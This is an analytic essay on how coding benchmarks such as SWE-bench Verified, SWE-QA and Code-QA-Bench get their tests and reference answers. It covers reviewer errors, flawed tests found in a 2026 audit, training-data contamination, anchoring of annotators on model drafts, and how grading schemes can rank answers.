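OpenAI knowingly accepted that the filter would remove some sound tasks, and described it as probably overzealous. That seems right for a benchmark with tasks to spare, because removing a sound task wastes three reviews, while keeping a flawed one distorts every later score.

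The false alarms do matter if they fall mostly on one kind of task. By the reviewers' estimates, 22.2% of the original tasks (about 377) would take an hour or more, and only 45 of those are in SWE-bench Verified. So roughly 12% of the long tasks were kept, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. Some of the long tasks surely should have been removed, since a bigger change has more details for the tests to check, but it also gives a cautious reviewer more to object to. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the result as a somewhat biased subset of real work, in which issues are clearly written and most fixes are small.

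OpenAI's results are decent evidence that the filter removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same agent harness. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which wouldn't happen if the filter had only removed hard tasks. Some of the discarded tasks still appear to have been solvable. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that passed review, those tasks account for 10.5 of the 16 percentage points in its SWE-bench score. The other 5.5 points would then come from the discarded tasks, of which it would have solved about 8%.

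OpenAI published no figures for how often the three reviewers agreed, but it released all the labels, so anyone can calculate agreement, including chance-corrected measures such as kappa. The missing figures matter because the table above is based on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, the second and third will catch few of the flaws the first missed.

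### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score had crept up from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team re-verified every issue that any of them flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve:

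- 49 tasks (35.5%) had narrow tests, which require a particular implementation and so fail other correct ones.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had wide tests, which check for functionality that the task description doesn't mention.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the diagrams to show them. The developers' fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which one of their test files imports by name. The issue never mentions that name. If an agent handles type hints correctly but gives its function another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in that file. SWE-bench's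 automatic filter for missing names did not remove the task.

The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task description asks for. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. A user reported that the function leaves out the answer x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developers' pull request fixed this issue and two others, and it also extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the description given to the agent covers only the missing zero. OpenAI reports that models often did what the description asked and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

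A benchmark maintainer could fix pylint-4551 by rewriting the test to check the diagram instead of the helper function. For sympy-18199, it would be better to add the other two issues to the description. OpenAI seems to have come to agree, because in its later audit of SWE-bench Pro it renamed wide tests "underspecified prompts" and narrow tests "overly strict tests".

### From 59.4% to at least 16%

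The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which made up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked those tasks because o3 had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so they should be far more common in the audited tasks than in the rest.

The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are flawed, even if the other 362 are all sound. If 5% of those 362 are also flawed, that adds about 18 tasks and raises the share to 20%.

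The unaudited tasks probably have some flaws. o3 solved them consistently, which shows that a solution can pass, but a model can pass a narrow test by happening to give a function the same name the developers did. Tests that accept wrong patches are a bigger gap in the audit, because they make a task easier to pass and an audit of tasks that a model fails tends to skip them.

The bound also depends on the engineers' judgement, and other people have reached lower figures. In June 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, looked at 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard systems had solved, checked 40 by hand and found 14 invalid. By applying that 35% rate to all the unsolved tasks, they estimated an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. The estimate rose to 10% when they also applied the rate to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved. They were deliberately strict,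 in one case counting a task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also checked negative minutes.

OpenAI's engineers still found a much higher share of flawed tasks. Chance doesn't explain the difference well, since the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 40 is about 22% to 51%. The two groups of tasks weren't the same, but a set that includes tasks o3 sometimes solved should contain fewer flaws than a set nobody solved. More likely, six engineers and a second team found more of the flaws.

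### Why three reviewers passed what six rejected

The 2024 rule means that none of the original reviewers gave any of these 82 tasks a label higher than 1. So three developers looked at the tests for pylint-4551, which import `get_annotation`, and each decided that most correct solutions would pass. OpenAI's instructions had warned them that the most common problems involved tests relying on a function name, variable name or error message that the issue doesn't mention, and had asked them to check for this carefully.

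Several differences between the two rounds might account for it:

| Possible reason | What OpenAI documented | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reviewers in 2024 read the pull request before judging the issue text | Knowing the fix made the issue look clearer, and the developers' choices more obvious, than they were |
| Model attempts | OpenAI selected the 2026 tasks by o3's failures | The engineers saw valid patches fail, or at least suspected that something was wrong with the tests |
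| Effort | Each task had three reviews in 2024, and at least six plus a second team in 2026 | The engineers also spent longer on each review |
| Threshold | In 2024 a task could stay if its tests might miss "unusual" solutions | Solutions that seemed unusual in 2024 turned out to be common once models had written many patches |

Independent mistakes by reviewers would explain only a few of the remaining flaws. With the detection and false alarm rates used earlier, a removal rate of 68.3% implies that about 40% of the original tasks were flawed, but only 3.4% of the surviving ones are. The audit found that at least 16.4% of the surviving tasks are flawed. If reviewers made mistakes independently, each would have to miss about half of all flaws to leave that many. The alternative is that reviewers are reasonably good on average but tend to miss the same flaws, so some got past all three.

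A shared blind spot seems especially plausible for narrow tests. To notice one by reading, a reviewer who has just studied one working solution has to imagine a different one and trace it through the test file. The problem is obvious to anyone who watches a different solution crash on an import error. OpenAI doesn't say whether its 2026 engineers saw o3's patches. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI sensibly had engineers reach their own verdicts before they looked at model transcripts, but it didn't report how many then changed their minds, which would have measured the effect directly.

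A looser standard in 2026 is the hardest explanation to assess. The written bar for calling a task flawed went up, since "extremely difficult or impossible" is worse than failing some reasonable solutions, but the engineers may not have applied it that way. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks. With a list of the 82 tasks, anyone could look up the reviews from 2024. If they were mostly 1s with low confidence ratings, the threshold would be the likely cause, whereas confident 0s would suggest that the reviewers missed the flaws.

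### When a model remembers the fix

Unfair tests should lower scores. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

One of them was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name, the approximate Django version that introduced it (4.1 or 4.2), and a plan to implement it. The parameter did not exist when the issue was open, so a developer working from the issue and the code could not have looked it up. GPT-5.2 could produce the name because its training data included material from after the fix, apparently Django's release notes.

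Contamination helps most on the tasks with unfair tests. A capable model can work out the fix for a fair task, so remembering it adds little. It can't work out the fix when narrow tests require a name that appears nowhere in what it receives. Suppose two equally capable models both solve all 418 sound tasks, and one of them also remembers the missing detail for half of the 82 flawed ones. That model scores 91.8% and the other scores 83.6%. The 8.2-point lead looks like better engineering ability even though it comes entirely from memory.

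Real scores have gone well past 83.6%. The testing company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on September 1, 2026, and has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. On 500 tasks, 97% is 485 passes, so at least 67 of them would have to come from the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged flawed. The model could have memorized solutions to these tasks. Many of the tasks may also have been more solvable than the engineers thought, and a strong model may be able to guess a name like `get_annotation` from the style of the surrounding code. The score alone can't separate these explanations, and both probably contribute.

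### Getting models to reveal what they remember

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the other model. It could vary its questions, the system prompt and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI later published.

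All three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only the task's ID for one Django issue, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the right line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them.

The other two published examples are less clear-cut. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and answered with a check for a missing username or password. The password check was not in the hint, so the answer does suggest memorization. OpenAI calls the answer the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check above the lines that look for the username under another field name, while the developers put it below them. GPT-5.2's placement could lock out users of a site that identifies people by email address.

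Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The gold patch deletes these lines, but they are still in the repository that an agent receives, so any agent can read them by opening the file. The example shows that Opus had seen Astropy's source code. It is weaker evidence that Opus had memorised the fix, especially since GPT-5's question had already described the behaviour the fix was meant to stop.

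OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks showed strong contamination. The probe can also miss contamination, because a model may have memorized the fix even if its output doesn't show it within 15 turns. OpenAI left out reasoning models. It also acknowledges that the three models it chose probably differ in capability, so the probe can't show which one had cleaner training data.

A model that can recall a patch when questioned may not use it when solving the task. OpenAI states that models that have seen a problem are more likely to solve it, and the `edit_only` case shows how that can happen during an ordinary attempt. But OpenAI published no comparison of success rates on remembered and unremembered tasks, which is needed to support the claim. Closed-book controls, which test what a model can do without the repository, are another way to investigate this.

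### The benchmark's standing in late 2026

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" under its Benchmark Reviews, an auditing scheme that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The same page still gives Epoch AI's older error estimate of 5–10%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 82 tasks.

In its own runs, Epoch AI uses 484 of the tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. It blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue, so an agent can't look up the developers' fix. These precautions guard against cheating during a run, but they don't help if the fix was in the model's training data.

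AI companies have started to mention this risk in footnotes. Ganhotra quotes one from the release of Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic says its memorisation screens flag some problems in SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI could make such a score possible for SWE-bench Verified by publishing the IDs of the 82 tasks. Anyone with stored results could then recalculate scores on the other 418, although those tasks might still have flaws the audit didn't look for.

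## Where the correct answer to a repository question comes from

A project's tests can't show whether a model has correctly explained how the project handles failed logins. Benchmark builders therefore store a reference answer for each question and compare the model's answer with it, so a mistake in the reference affects every verdict that relies on it. Some builders take their references from developers' forums, and others have a model write them, with or without human revision. For a limited class of questions, builders can get the answer by running the program.

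### Answers that the asker accepted

On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called StackRepoQA from such answers. They searched Stack Overflow for the names of 420 active Java projects and found 233,175 questions. They sampled about seven to ten questions with accepted answers per project and dropped projects that had fewer than seven, which left 1,318 questions about 134 projects.

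Searching by name also finds questions that mention a project only in passing. A developer with over 15 years of Java experience read all 1,318 questions and marked 249 (19%) as unrelated to the project. Two other people checked a fifth of the questions and agreed with every label. The unrelated questions remain in the dataset as controls.

People checked whether each question was about the project, but nobody checked whether the answer was right. Alebachew and colleagues treat the asker's acceptance of an answer as "a practical proxy for correctness" and acknowledge that it is no guarantee. Acceptance shows that a real developer needed the answer and was satisfied with it. That is decent evidence that a fix for an error is correct, because the asker could try it, but weaker evidence that an explanation is correct. Suppose a user asks why a page keeps showing old data and accepts the answer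 "restart the server". Restarting works because it empties a cache whose entries never expire. A model's answer that describes the cache explains the problem better than the accepted answer does, but a grader who compares the two may mark the model's answer wrong.

Accepted answers also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, collected 52,177 answers on which a user had commented with a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated". In a hand-checked sample, about 75% of these answers were obsolete. Of all the flagged answers, 44.1% were accepted answers, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had later accepted a different one. They estimated that users updated only about a fifth of obsolete answers after someone pointed out the problem. These figures cover only flagged answers, so they don't show how common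 obsolete answers are across the site.

In 58.4% of cases, the comment flagging an answer as obsolete came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already obsolete when it was posted. A benchmark builder therefore can't fully solve the problem by pairing each answer with the code as it stood on the day of posting.

Other answers are right for one version of a project but wrong for a later one. A commenter in the 2019 study notes that an accepted answer about Rails, a framework for building websites, is obsolete from version 3.0.0 onwards, though it would still help someone using an older version. The projects in StackRepoQA have a median age of almost 12 years, and the published pipeline has no step that matches a question to the version its answer describes. If the reference describes code from 2013 and the agent searches a copy from 2025, an agent that reads the code accurately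 will contradict the reference, while one that repeats the old forum answer from memory will agree with it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *CoReQA*, used GitHub issue threads instead. They started with 1.6 million closed issues from 218 popular repositories in four programming languages. They kept issues that included code and had at least three comments with a positive reaction from other users, such as a thumbs-up or a rocket. Further filtering, partly by a language model, left 1,563 issues from 176 repositories. A model rewrote each issue as a question and then wrote the reference answer from the thread.

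The prompt for that last step contained the issue, the comments and the name of the repository, but none of its code, so the model could summarise the comments but not check them against the code. Positive reactions are weak evidence that a comment is correct, because a comment that only promises a fix can also receive them. Chen and colleagues inspected the questions and checked a subset of the finished pairs by hand.

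Many of these questions also have several good answers. One is about how to make TipTap, a text editor component, submit a comment when the user presses Enter but start a new line when the user presses Enter with Shift, Ctrl or Cmd. The reference answer is to use `addKeyboardShortcuts`. A developer could probably catch the key press another way, and a grader with only this reference might reject that solution. The same risk applies to RepoProbe, for which Yang and colleagues took accepted answers from GitHub Discussions.

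### Drafts that people revise

For *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) wanted questions like those developers ask, without depending on answers developers had already written. A model extracted 127,415 questions from GitHub issues. The researchers sorted a sample by type and wrote templates for the common types, such as which classes inherit from a given class. A model then filled in the templates for 15 Python projects. After human screening, 48 questions remained for each project, 720 in total. An earlier version had 576 questions from 12 projects.

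They produced the reference answers in four steps:

1. A program indexes the project's functions and classes, and retrieves the pieces that seem relevant to the question.
2. A language model drafts an answer from the retrieved material, with help from four experienced developers. Its instructions are to cite code locations and add nothing from elsewhere.
3. Experts check every claim in the draft, fill gaps and improve the wording. Two experts answer each question independently. If they disagree significantly, a third joins them and they discuss it until they reach a consensus.
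4. The team discards questions that are still ambiguous, and answers that it can't support from the code or documentation.

Checking every claim is a good way to catch false statements, but it does much less to catch omissions. If the first step fails to retrieve a configuration file, the draft won't mention it, and a reviewer can confirm every sentence and still approve an incomplete answer. To notice the gap, the reviewer would have to search the project from scratch, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. The references average 267 words and draw on about three files each, so there is a lot that a draft could leave out.

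It is also unclear how independent the two experts were. Peng and colleagues don't say whether the experts wrote their answers before or after reading the draft. The experts worked with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model. If both read the draft before answering or asked Cursor the same question, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources more clearly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, explored each repository in a sandbox (an isolated environment where the project can run) and wrote questions with reference answers. Human annotators then explored the code themselves and wrote their own answers. Comparing the two versions exposed errors and missing details, and experts resolved the remaining issues. The final set has 260 questions about 26 lesser-known Python projects.

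This is a better design than correcting a draft, because anything that only one side found shows up as a difference between the two answers. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often the people and the agent disagreed, or which was usually right. Those numbers would have helped readers judge how far to trust references that an agent writes alone.

An earlier filtering step probably made the annotators' job harder by raising the share of wrong drafts. To remove questions that models can answer without the repository, the researchers had three models answer from memory. An LLM judge scored these answers against Claude Code's unchecked drafts, and questions with high scores were dropped as too easy. But a low score can mean either that the question is hard or that the draft is wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the filter drops half of the questions with correct drafts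 but none with wrong drafts, then 100 of the remaining 550 drafts are wrong. The error rate rises from 10% to 18% before the annotators see the drafts.

### Do drafts anchor their reviewers?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a value they see first. The clearest test of its effect on reference answers comes from *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which studied the common practice of making a reference by correcting a parser's output. A parser is a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other.

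They used 360 sentences, two parsers (Turbo and RBG) and five trained annotators. For each sentence, one annotator wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected Turbo's output and a fourth corrected RBG's, without knowing where it came from. This produced three references for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both parsers against each. The scores are the percentage of words whose grammatical link matched the reference:

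| The annotator corrected | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score equally well against the human reference, but each leads by three to four points when the reference started as its own output. Each also scores higher against the reference that started as the other's output than against the human one, presumably because the parsers share some tendencies.

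The parser-based references were also worse than the human one. Where they differed from it, the fifth annotator, who didn't know which was which, preferred the human version in 57% to 64% of cases. That share rose to between 74% and 85% where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made. Many of the choices that reviewers approved were probably mistakes.

The effect may not be the same size for questions about code. Approving a one-word label takes a fraction of a second, and a developer may think harder about a paragraph. But checking a paragraph is also more work, and there is some evidence that extra work leads people to miss errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked values that an AI had extracted from emissions tables. When they had to supply a correction for each error they reported, they reported fewer errors and missed more. Participants with a more negative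 attitude to AI missed fewer. Someone reviewing a long reference answer faces similar extra work, because rejecting a paragraph means writing a new one.

It is uncertain whether expertise protects reviewers from anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowdworkers who labelled subjective material, and leaves open whether specialists would resist it better. The annotators in the parsing study had months of practice and were still anchored. None of these experiments involved developers reviewing explanations of code.

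Using a model as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a judge's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the material it received included a wrong label from an earlier review. The format of the material also changed, so the label may not account for the whole drop.

A simple precaution is to show annotators the model's output only after they have recorded their own judgement. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), who were labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, worked in this order, and the model still found some examples that people had overlooked. SWE-QA-Pro follows much the same order if its annotators finished their own answers before they saw Claude Code's.

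### Answers that come before their questions

A model that receives a question first may produce an answer even if the repository doesn't contain one. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, reversed the order so that every question starts from something an agent has found in the code. The pipeline is fully automatic and covers ten well-known Python projects, each fixed at a published commit:

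1. A program splits the project's documentation into passages and selects the ones that seem most informative about the code.
2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 takes one passage as its topic and explores the code with tools for reading files, listing directories and searching. It has to follow the code at least one level deeper than the passage does and include facts that the documentation lacks.
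3. The agent writes an answer with at least three items of evidence, each naming a file and a function. A program checks that the key files exist.
4. A language model compares the answer with the documentation passage and returns pass, warn or fail. The pipeline drops the failures.
5. A second check, the code-only audit, uses a copy of the key files without comments or documentation. A model goes through the answer and keeps the claims that this code supports, rewrites those it partly supports, and removes the rest.
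6. The agent turns the finished answer into a question of about 25 words and a list of key points for the grader.

This produced 528 questions. The researchers also made 100 questions whose answers do need the documentation, and for these they skipped the code-only audit.

The method makes it likely that each question has an answer in the repository, but the checks on that answer are weaker than they look. Step 4 checks facts against the documentation, so it can't check the facts that step 2 requires, which aren't in the documentation. The documentation may also be wrong, like the README in the timeout example, in which case a correct answer could fail. The code-only audit covers only the files that the agent identified as important, so it leaves out any file the agent missed.

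The fact check returned "pass" for 38.4% of answers and "warn" for the other 61.6%. Zhang, Qu and colleagues kept the answers with warnings, which they say indicate minor discrepancies such as slight imprecision. Since the two figures add up to 100%, either no answers failed or the figures exclude those that did. No person has validated the answers, although the researchers plan a human evaluation.

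Writing a question from an existing answer can also leave the question too vague. An agent chooses which details to include after spending many steps on one part of a project, but the 25-word question may not specify them. Someone who sees only the question might give an equally accurate answer with different details and lose points.

### The same model as author and candidate

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the references for Code-QA-Bench and was also one of the four models tested on it. The parsing experiment suggests that writing the references should help its score. As precautions, the researchers used a judge from another company, GPT-5.4, and in the main test they gave the agents no access to the documentation that Claude had when it wrote the references.

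A separate judge prevents a model from grading its own work, but it doesn't fix a wrong reference. If Claude misread a function when it wrote the reference and misreads it again in the test, an accurate judge will find that the two answers match, and will mark down a model that reads the function correctly.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues argue that any bias is negligible in the main test, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.892 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Claude scored 0.891. These scores rule out a bias large enough to put Claude clearly in front, but a smaller one is still possible, because DeepSeek might have led by several points on neutral references. When the agents also had the documentation, Claude led by 0.918 to 0.899, and the researchers themselves attribute Claude's gain from the documentation to its role as author.

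Berzak and colleagues could measure the bias because they had a human reference on which the two parsers tied. Code-QA-Bench has no such reference. An easier test would be to have DeepSeek write a second set of references for the same projects and see whether the models' ranking changes. This wouldn't reveal errors that both models make, but it would show how much each model's score rises when it writes the references.

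Human review reduces the problem but may not remove it. On SWE-QA-Pro, where Claude Code drafted the reference answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 40.7 points out of 50, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 39.5. A slight bias in the references could account for this 1.2-point lead, although Claude may also be better at these questions.

### Answers from running the program

For some questions, a computer can produce the reference answer. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) built the RepoReason benchmark from the automated tests of seven Python projects. A test usually ends with an assertion, a line that states what some value should be. In RepoReason, that value is hidden, and an agent has to work it out by reading the project's code.

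Models may have seen the original tests in training, so the researchers changed them. Suppose a test creates a cache with room for three items, adds five, and asserts `len(cache) == 3`. The pipeline would handle it like this:

1. A language model rewrites the test with different names and inputs, say room for four items and seven additions. It keeps the test's calls to the project's code in the same order.
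2. The model replaces the assertion with an instruction to print the value.
3. The pipeline runs the test and records what the program prints, which is 4.
4. The model writes a new assertion with the recorded value, and the pipeline runs the test again.

A task is kept only if the test runs without errors, the new assertion passes, and the order of the calls is unchanged. The language model can make mistakes when rewriting the test, but it does not determine the answer. Agents may read files but not run anything, because they could otherwise print the value.

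The protocol also excludes values that could differ between runs, such as timestamps, random identifiers and memory addresses. It excludes assertions like `x > 10`, which many values satisfy. Each of the 2,492 remaining tasks has a single answer that anyone with the same code and environment can reproduce.

Developers write assertions to specify what a program should do, whereas RepoReason's new assertions record what it did. If the changed inputs trigger a bug, the buggy result becomes the reference answer. That answer is correct when the question is what the code returns, but not when it is what the code should return. The second run doesn't catch the bug because the program produces the same wrong result again.

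Another limitation is that Li and colleagues left out tests that depend on timing, randomness or outside systems, and projects such as NumPy whose core isn't written in Python, although developers have plenty of questions about all of these.

### What running the code can settle

Execution could supply reference answers for more questions than RepoReason asks, but not for all of them:

| Question | Can running the code settle it? |
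|---|---|
| What does this function return for an empty list? | Yes, for a given commit and environment |
| Which plugins load when the program starts? | Yes, for one stated configuration |
| Where does the project define this class? | Usually a search is enough |
| Does anything still call this function? | Only if the answer is yes. A run without a call leaves other inputs open |
| Why does the project load its settings late? | No |

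The last question is about design rationale, the reasons behind a developer's choice. Such questions are common. When Peng and colleagues had a model classify the questions from GitHub issues, 23.1% asked why something was the way it was. Running the program could show that loading settings late makes it start faster, but the developers may have done it for another reason, perhaps because two files each needed the other to load first. The best evidence is what they wrote at the time in a commit message, an issue or a comment. If they wrote nothing, an expert can offer only a plausible reconstruction.

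A quarter of Code-QA-Bench's questions ask why. Code-QA-Bench treats those in its main set as answerable from patterns in the code, such as defensive checks. These patterns show what a design achieves, which is often a good clue to why a developer chose it. But if a developer explained the real reason only in a comment, the code-only audit would remove that reason from the reference answer. The reference answer might then be a sensible guess, and an agent that gave the real reason could lose points.

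### What a label needs

A correctness label on a repository answer is only as reliable as the reference answer used to assign it. The failures above suggest what a builder should record along with that reference.

The first requirement is a pinned commit. Without one, a correct reference answer can become wrong when the project changes, possibly without anyone noticing. Code-QA-Bench publishes the commit for each project, so anyone can open the code its answers describe.

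The commit specifies only the project's own files, so the label also needs a stated configuration. One StackRepoQA question is about an error when inserting data into the Cassandra database from a server built with the DropWizard framework. The answer depends on the user's own code and on how that code, Cassandra and DropWizard work together. For a question like this, the configuration should include the versions of the other software and any settings that affect the result.

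The question must also have a determinate answer, though that answer can allow more than one wording or solution. For the TipTap question, the reference could describe what the editor has to do when the user presses each combination of keys, and any code that does this would be correct. A builder can check that the answer is determinate with Anthropic's test of whether two experts independently agree, as long as neither sees a draft first. If they give different but defensible answers, the builder should rewrite the question, as SWE-QA-Pro's annotators did with ambiguous ones, because a majority vote would only hide the ambiguity.

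Benchmark creators should record which model or person wrote each answer, who checked it, whether the checker had already seen a draft, and what the checker ran. This takes little effort and lets other researchers test for the biases described above. They could leave out questions whose reference answers came from the model under test, or compare scores on Code-QA-Bench's "pass" answers with scores on its "warn" answers.

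Finally, a benchmark needs a category for unanswerable questions. SWE-QA discards questions whose answers its experts can't support, which is reasonable if the aim is a clean set of references. But a benchmark with only answerable questions can't penalize a model for inventing answers where none exist. Alebachew and colleagues note that many questions about understanding programs have no canonical answer, so such cases are common in practice. The label should record why a question can't be answered, because the right response depends on the reason. For example, a good response explains what the answer depends on when the configuration is missing, and points out the mistake when the question asks about a function that doesn't exist.

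"Unanswerable" is also the hardest label to verify. Two experts who search a repository for the reason behind a design decision and find nothing may both have overlooked the same commit message. The record should list where they looked, so that someone who finds the message later can correct the label.

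## Turning a reference answer into a verdict: scores, facts and rubrics

Even with a sound reference answer, someone has to decide how much to lower a model's score for leaving out a fact or getting one wrong. Some benchmark builders leave this to an LLM judge's overall impression, while others split the reference into facts and give each one a value. The choice can change which of two answers scores higher, so it partly determines what the benchmark measures.

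### One wrong answer under six grading methods

In the earlier project, four files bear on a timeout. Suppose the question now names the environment: "What timeout applies in production when the caller passes none?" The reference answer is "The timeout is 10 seconds. client.py uses settings.timeout, which reads HTTP_TIMEOUT, and production.env sets that to 10." A model answers "The timeout is 30 seconds. client.py uses settings.timeout, which reads HTTP_TIMEOUT, and the default for that is 30." This answer describes client.py and settings.py correctly but overlooks production.env, so its number is wrong.

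The reference contains four facts: the value, the use of settings.timeout, the variable behind that setting, and the line in production.env. The judge's scores below are guesses, but the rest comes from counting.

| Grading method | How it works | Grade for "30 seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A program counts how many of the reference's words appear in the answer | 12 of 17 words (71%) |
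| One overall score | A judge compares the two texts and picks a number | Perhaps 3 out of 10, or 6 if the judge gives credit for the tracing |
| Several dimensions | A judge gives up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence | Perhaps 5 + 8 + 18 + 18 + 15 = 64 out of 100 |
| Recall of facts | A judge checks whether each of the four facts appears | 2 of 4 (50%) |
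| Weighted checklist | The value is worth 4 points, production.env 3, the other two facts 1 each, and clarity 1 | 3 out of 10 |
| All items required | The answer passes only if all four facts appear | Fail |

Suppose another model answers only "10 seconds". It gets 12% for word overlap and 25% for recall of facts, so both methods rank it below the wrong answer. The weighted checklist gives it 5 points and ranks it above the wrong answer. It still fails if all items are required, which is fair only if the person asking wanted the explanation as well as the number.

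Word overlap takes little compute and needs no judge, but it is a poor way to score explanations because equivalent answers can be worded differently. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) describe a question about two ways of looking up a value in a table. "Yes, there is a difference if the key is missing" and "No, there is no difference if the key is present" are equivalent answers to it.

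Recall of facts avoids this problem because a judge can recognise a fact in any wording. Qodo's *DeepCodeBench*, a set of 1,144 questions about eight open-source repositories, uses a version of this method that Qodo traces to a 2003 question-answering competition. Qodo extracts the separate facts from each reference answer, and a language model checks whether each one appears in the response. Qodo also grades the reference answers, which should get close to full marks if the extraction and checking both work.

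The result depends on which facts go on the list. One of Qodo's questions is how two classes in the Transformers library prevent objects from sharing mutable data. The essential answer is that each object gets its own copy of the default values. The reference also mentions that the classes rebuild two size settings with a helper function. If that detail is listed as a fact, a complete answer loses credit for leaving it out. Under Qodo's instructions, questions should ideally need only one short sentence in reply, so a good reply could easily miss facts from a longer reference.

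### Clear, relevant and wrong

Peng and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade SWE-QA answers against the reference. It gives 1 to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence, for a total out of 100. It grades each answer five times, and a majority vote settles the score for each dimension. The judge must reserve 16 points and above for answers that closely match the reference, and choose the lower band when in doubt.

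Only the correctness and completeness scores depend directly on whether the answer contains the right facts. A wrong answer can still be clear and relevant. In one example, GPT-5.1 was asked how a test of glossary references connects to the translation system in Sphinx, a documentation generator. It described the general mechanism but attributed the check to the wrong component and omitted the class and method responsible. It got 5 points for correctness and 4 for completeness, but high scores for clarity and relevance.

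The published averages show how much this matters:

| System | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 without the repository | 7.41 | 4.93 | 15.23 | 15.75 | 8.15 | 51.47 |
| GLM-4.6 with SWE-agent | 12.31 | 12.37 | 16.15 | 14.81 | 14.21 | 69.85 |
| Cursor | 12.11 | 11.44 | 17.21 | 16.01 | 13.89 | 70.66 |

When Kimi K2 answered from memory, 60% of its points came from relevance and clarity. GLM-4.6 with SWE-agent, a harness for exploring repositories, scored higher than Cursor on correctness, completeness and coherence, but Cursor has the higher total because it scored higher on relevance and clarity. The totals differ by less than a point, which could be noise, but a reader using them to find the more accurate system would pick the wrong one. GPT-5.1 without access to the repository had the highest clarity score of any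 system. Giving a model tools usually lowered its clarity score, perhaps because its answers became longer and more detailed.

Applying a pass mark to the total makes the problem worse. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) reused SWE-QA's scoring and counted an answer as correct if it reached 70 points. An answer with 17 for relevance, 17 for clarity and 15 for coherence needs only 21 of the other 40 points to pass. It could pass with 10 for correctness, which on SWE-QA's scale means several errors that significantly affect understanding.

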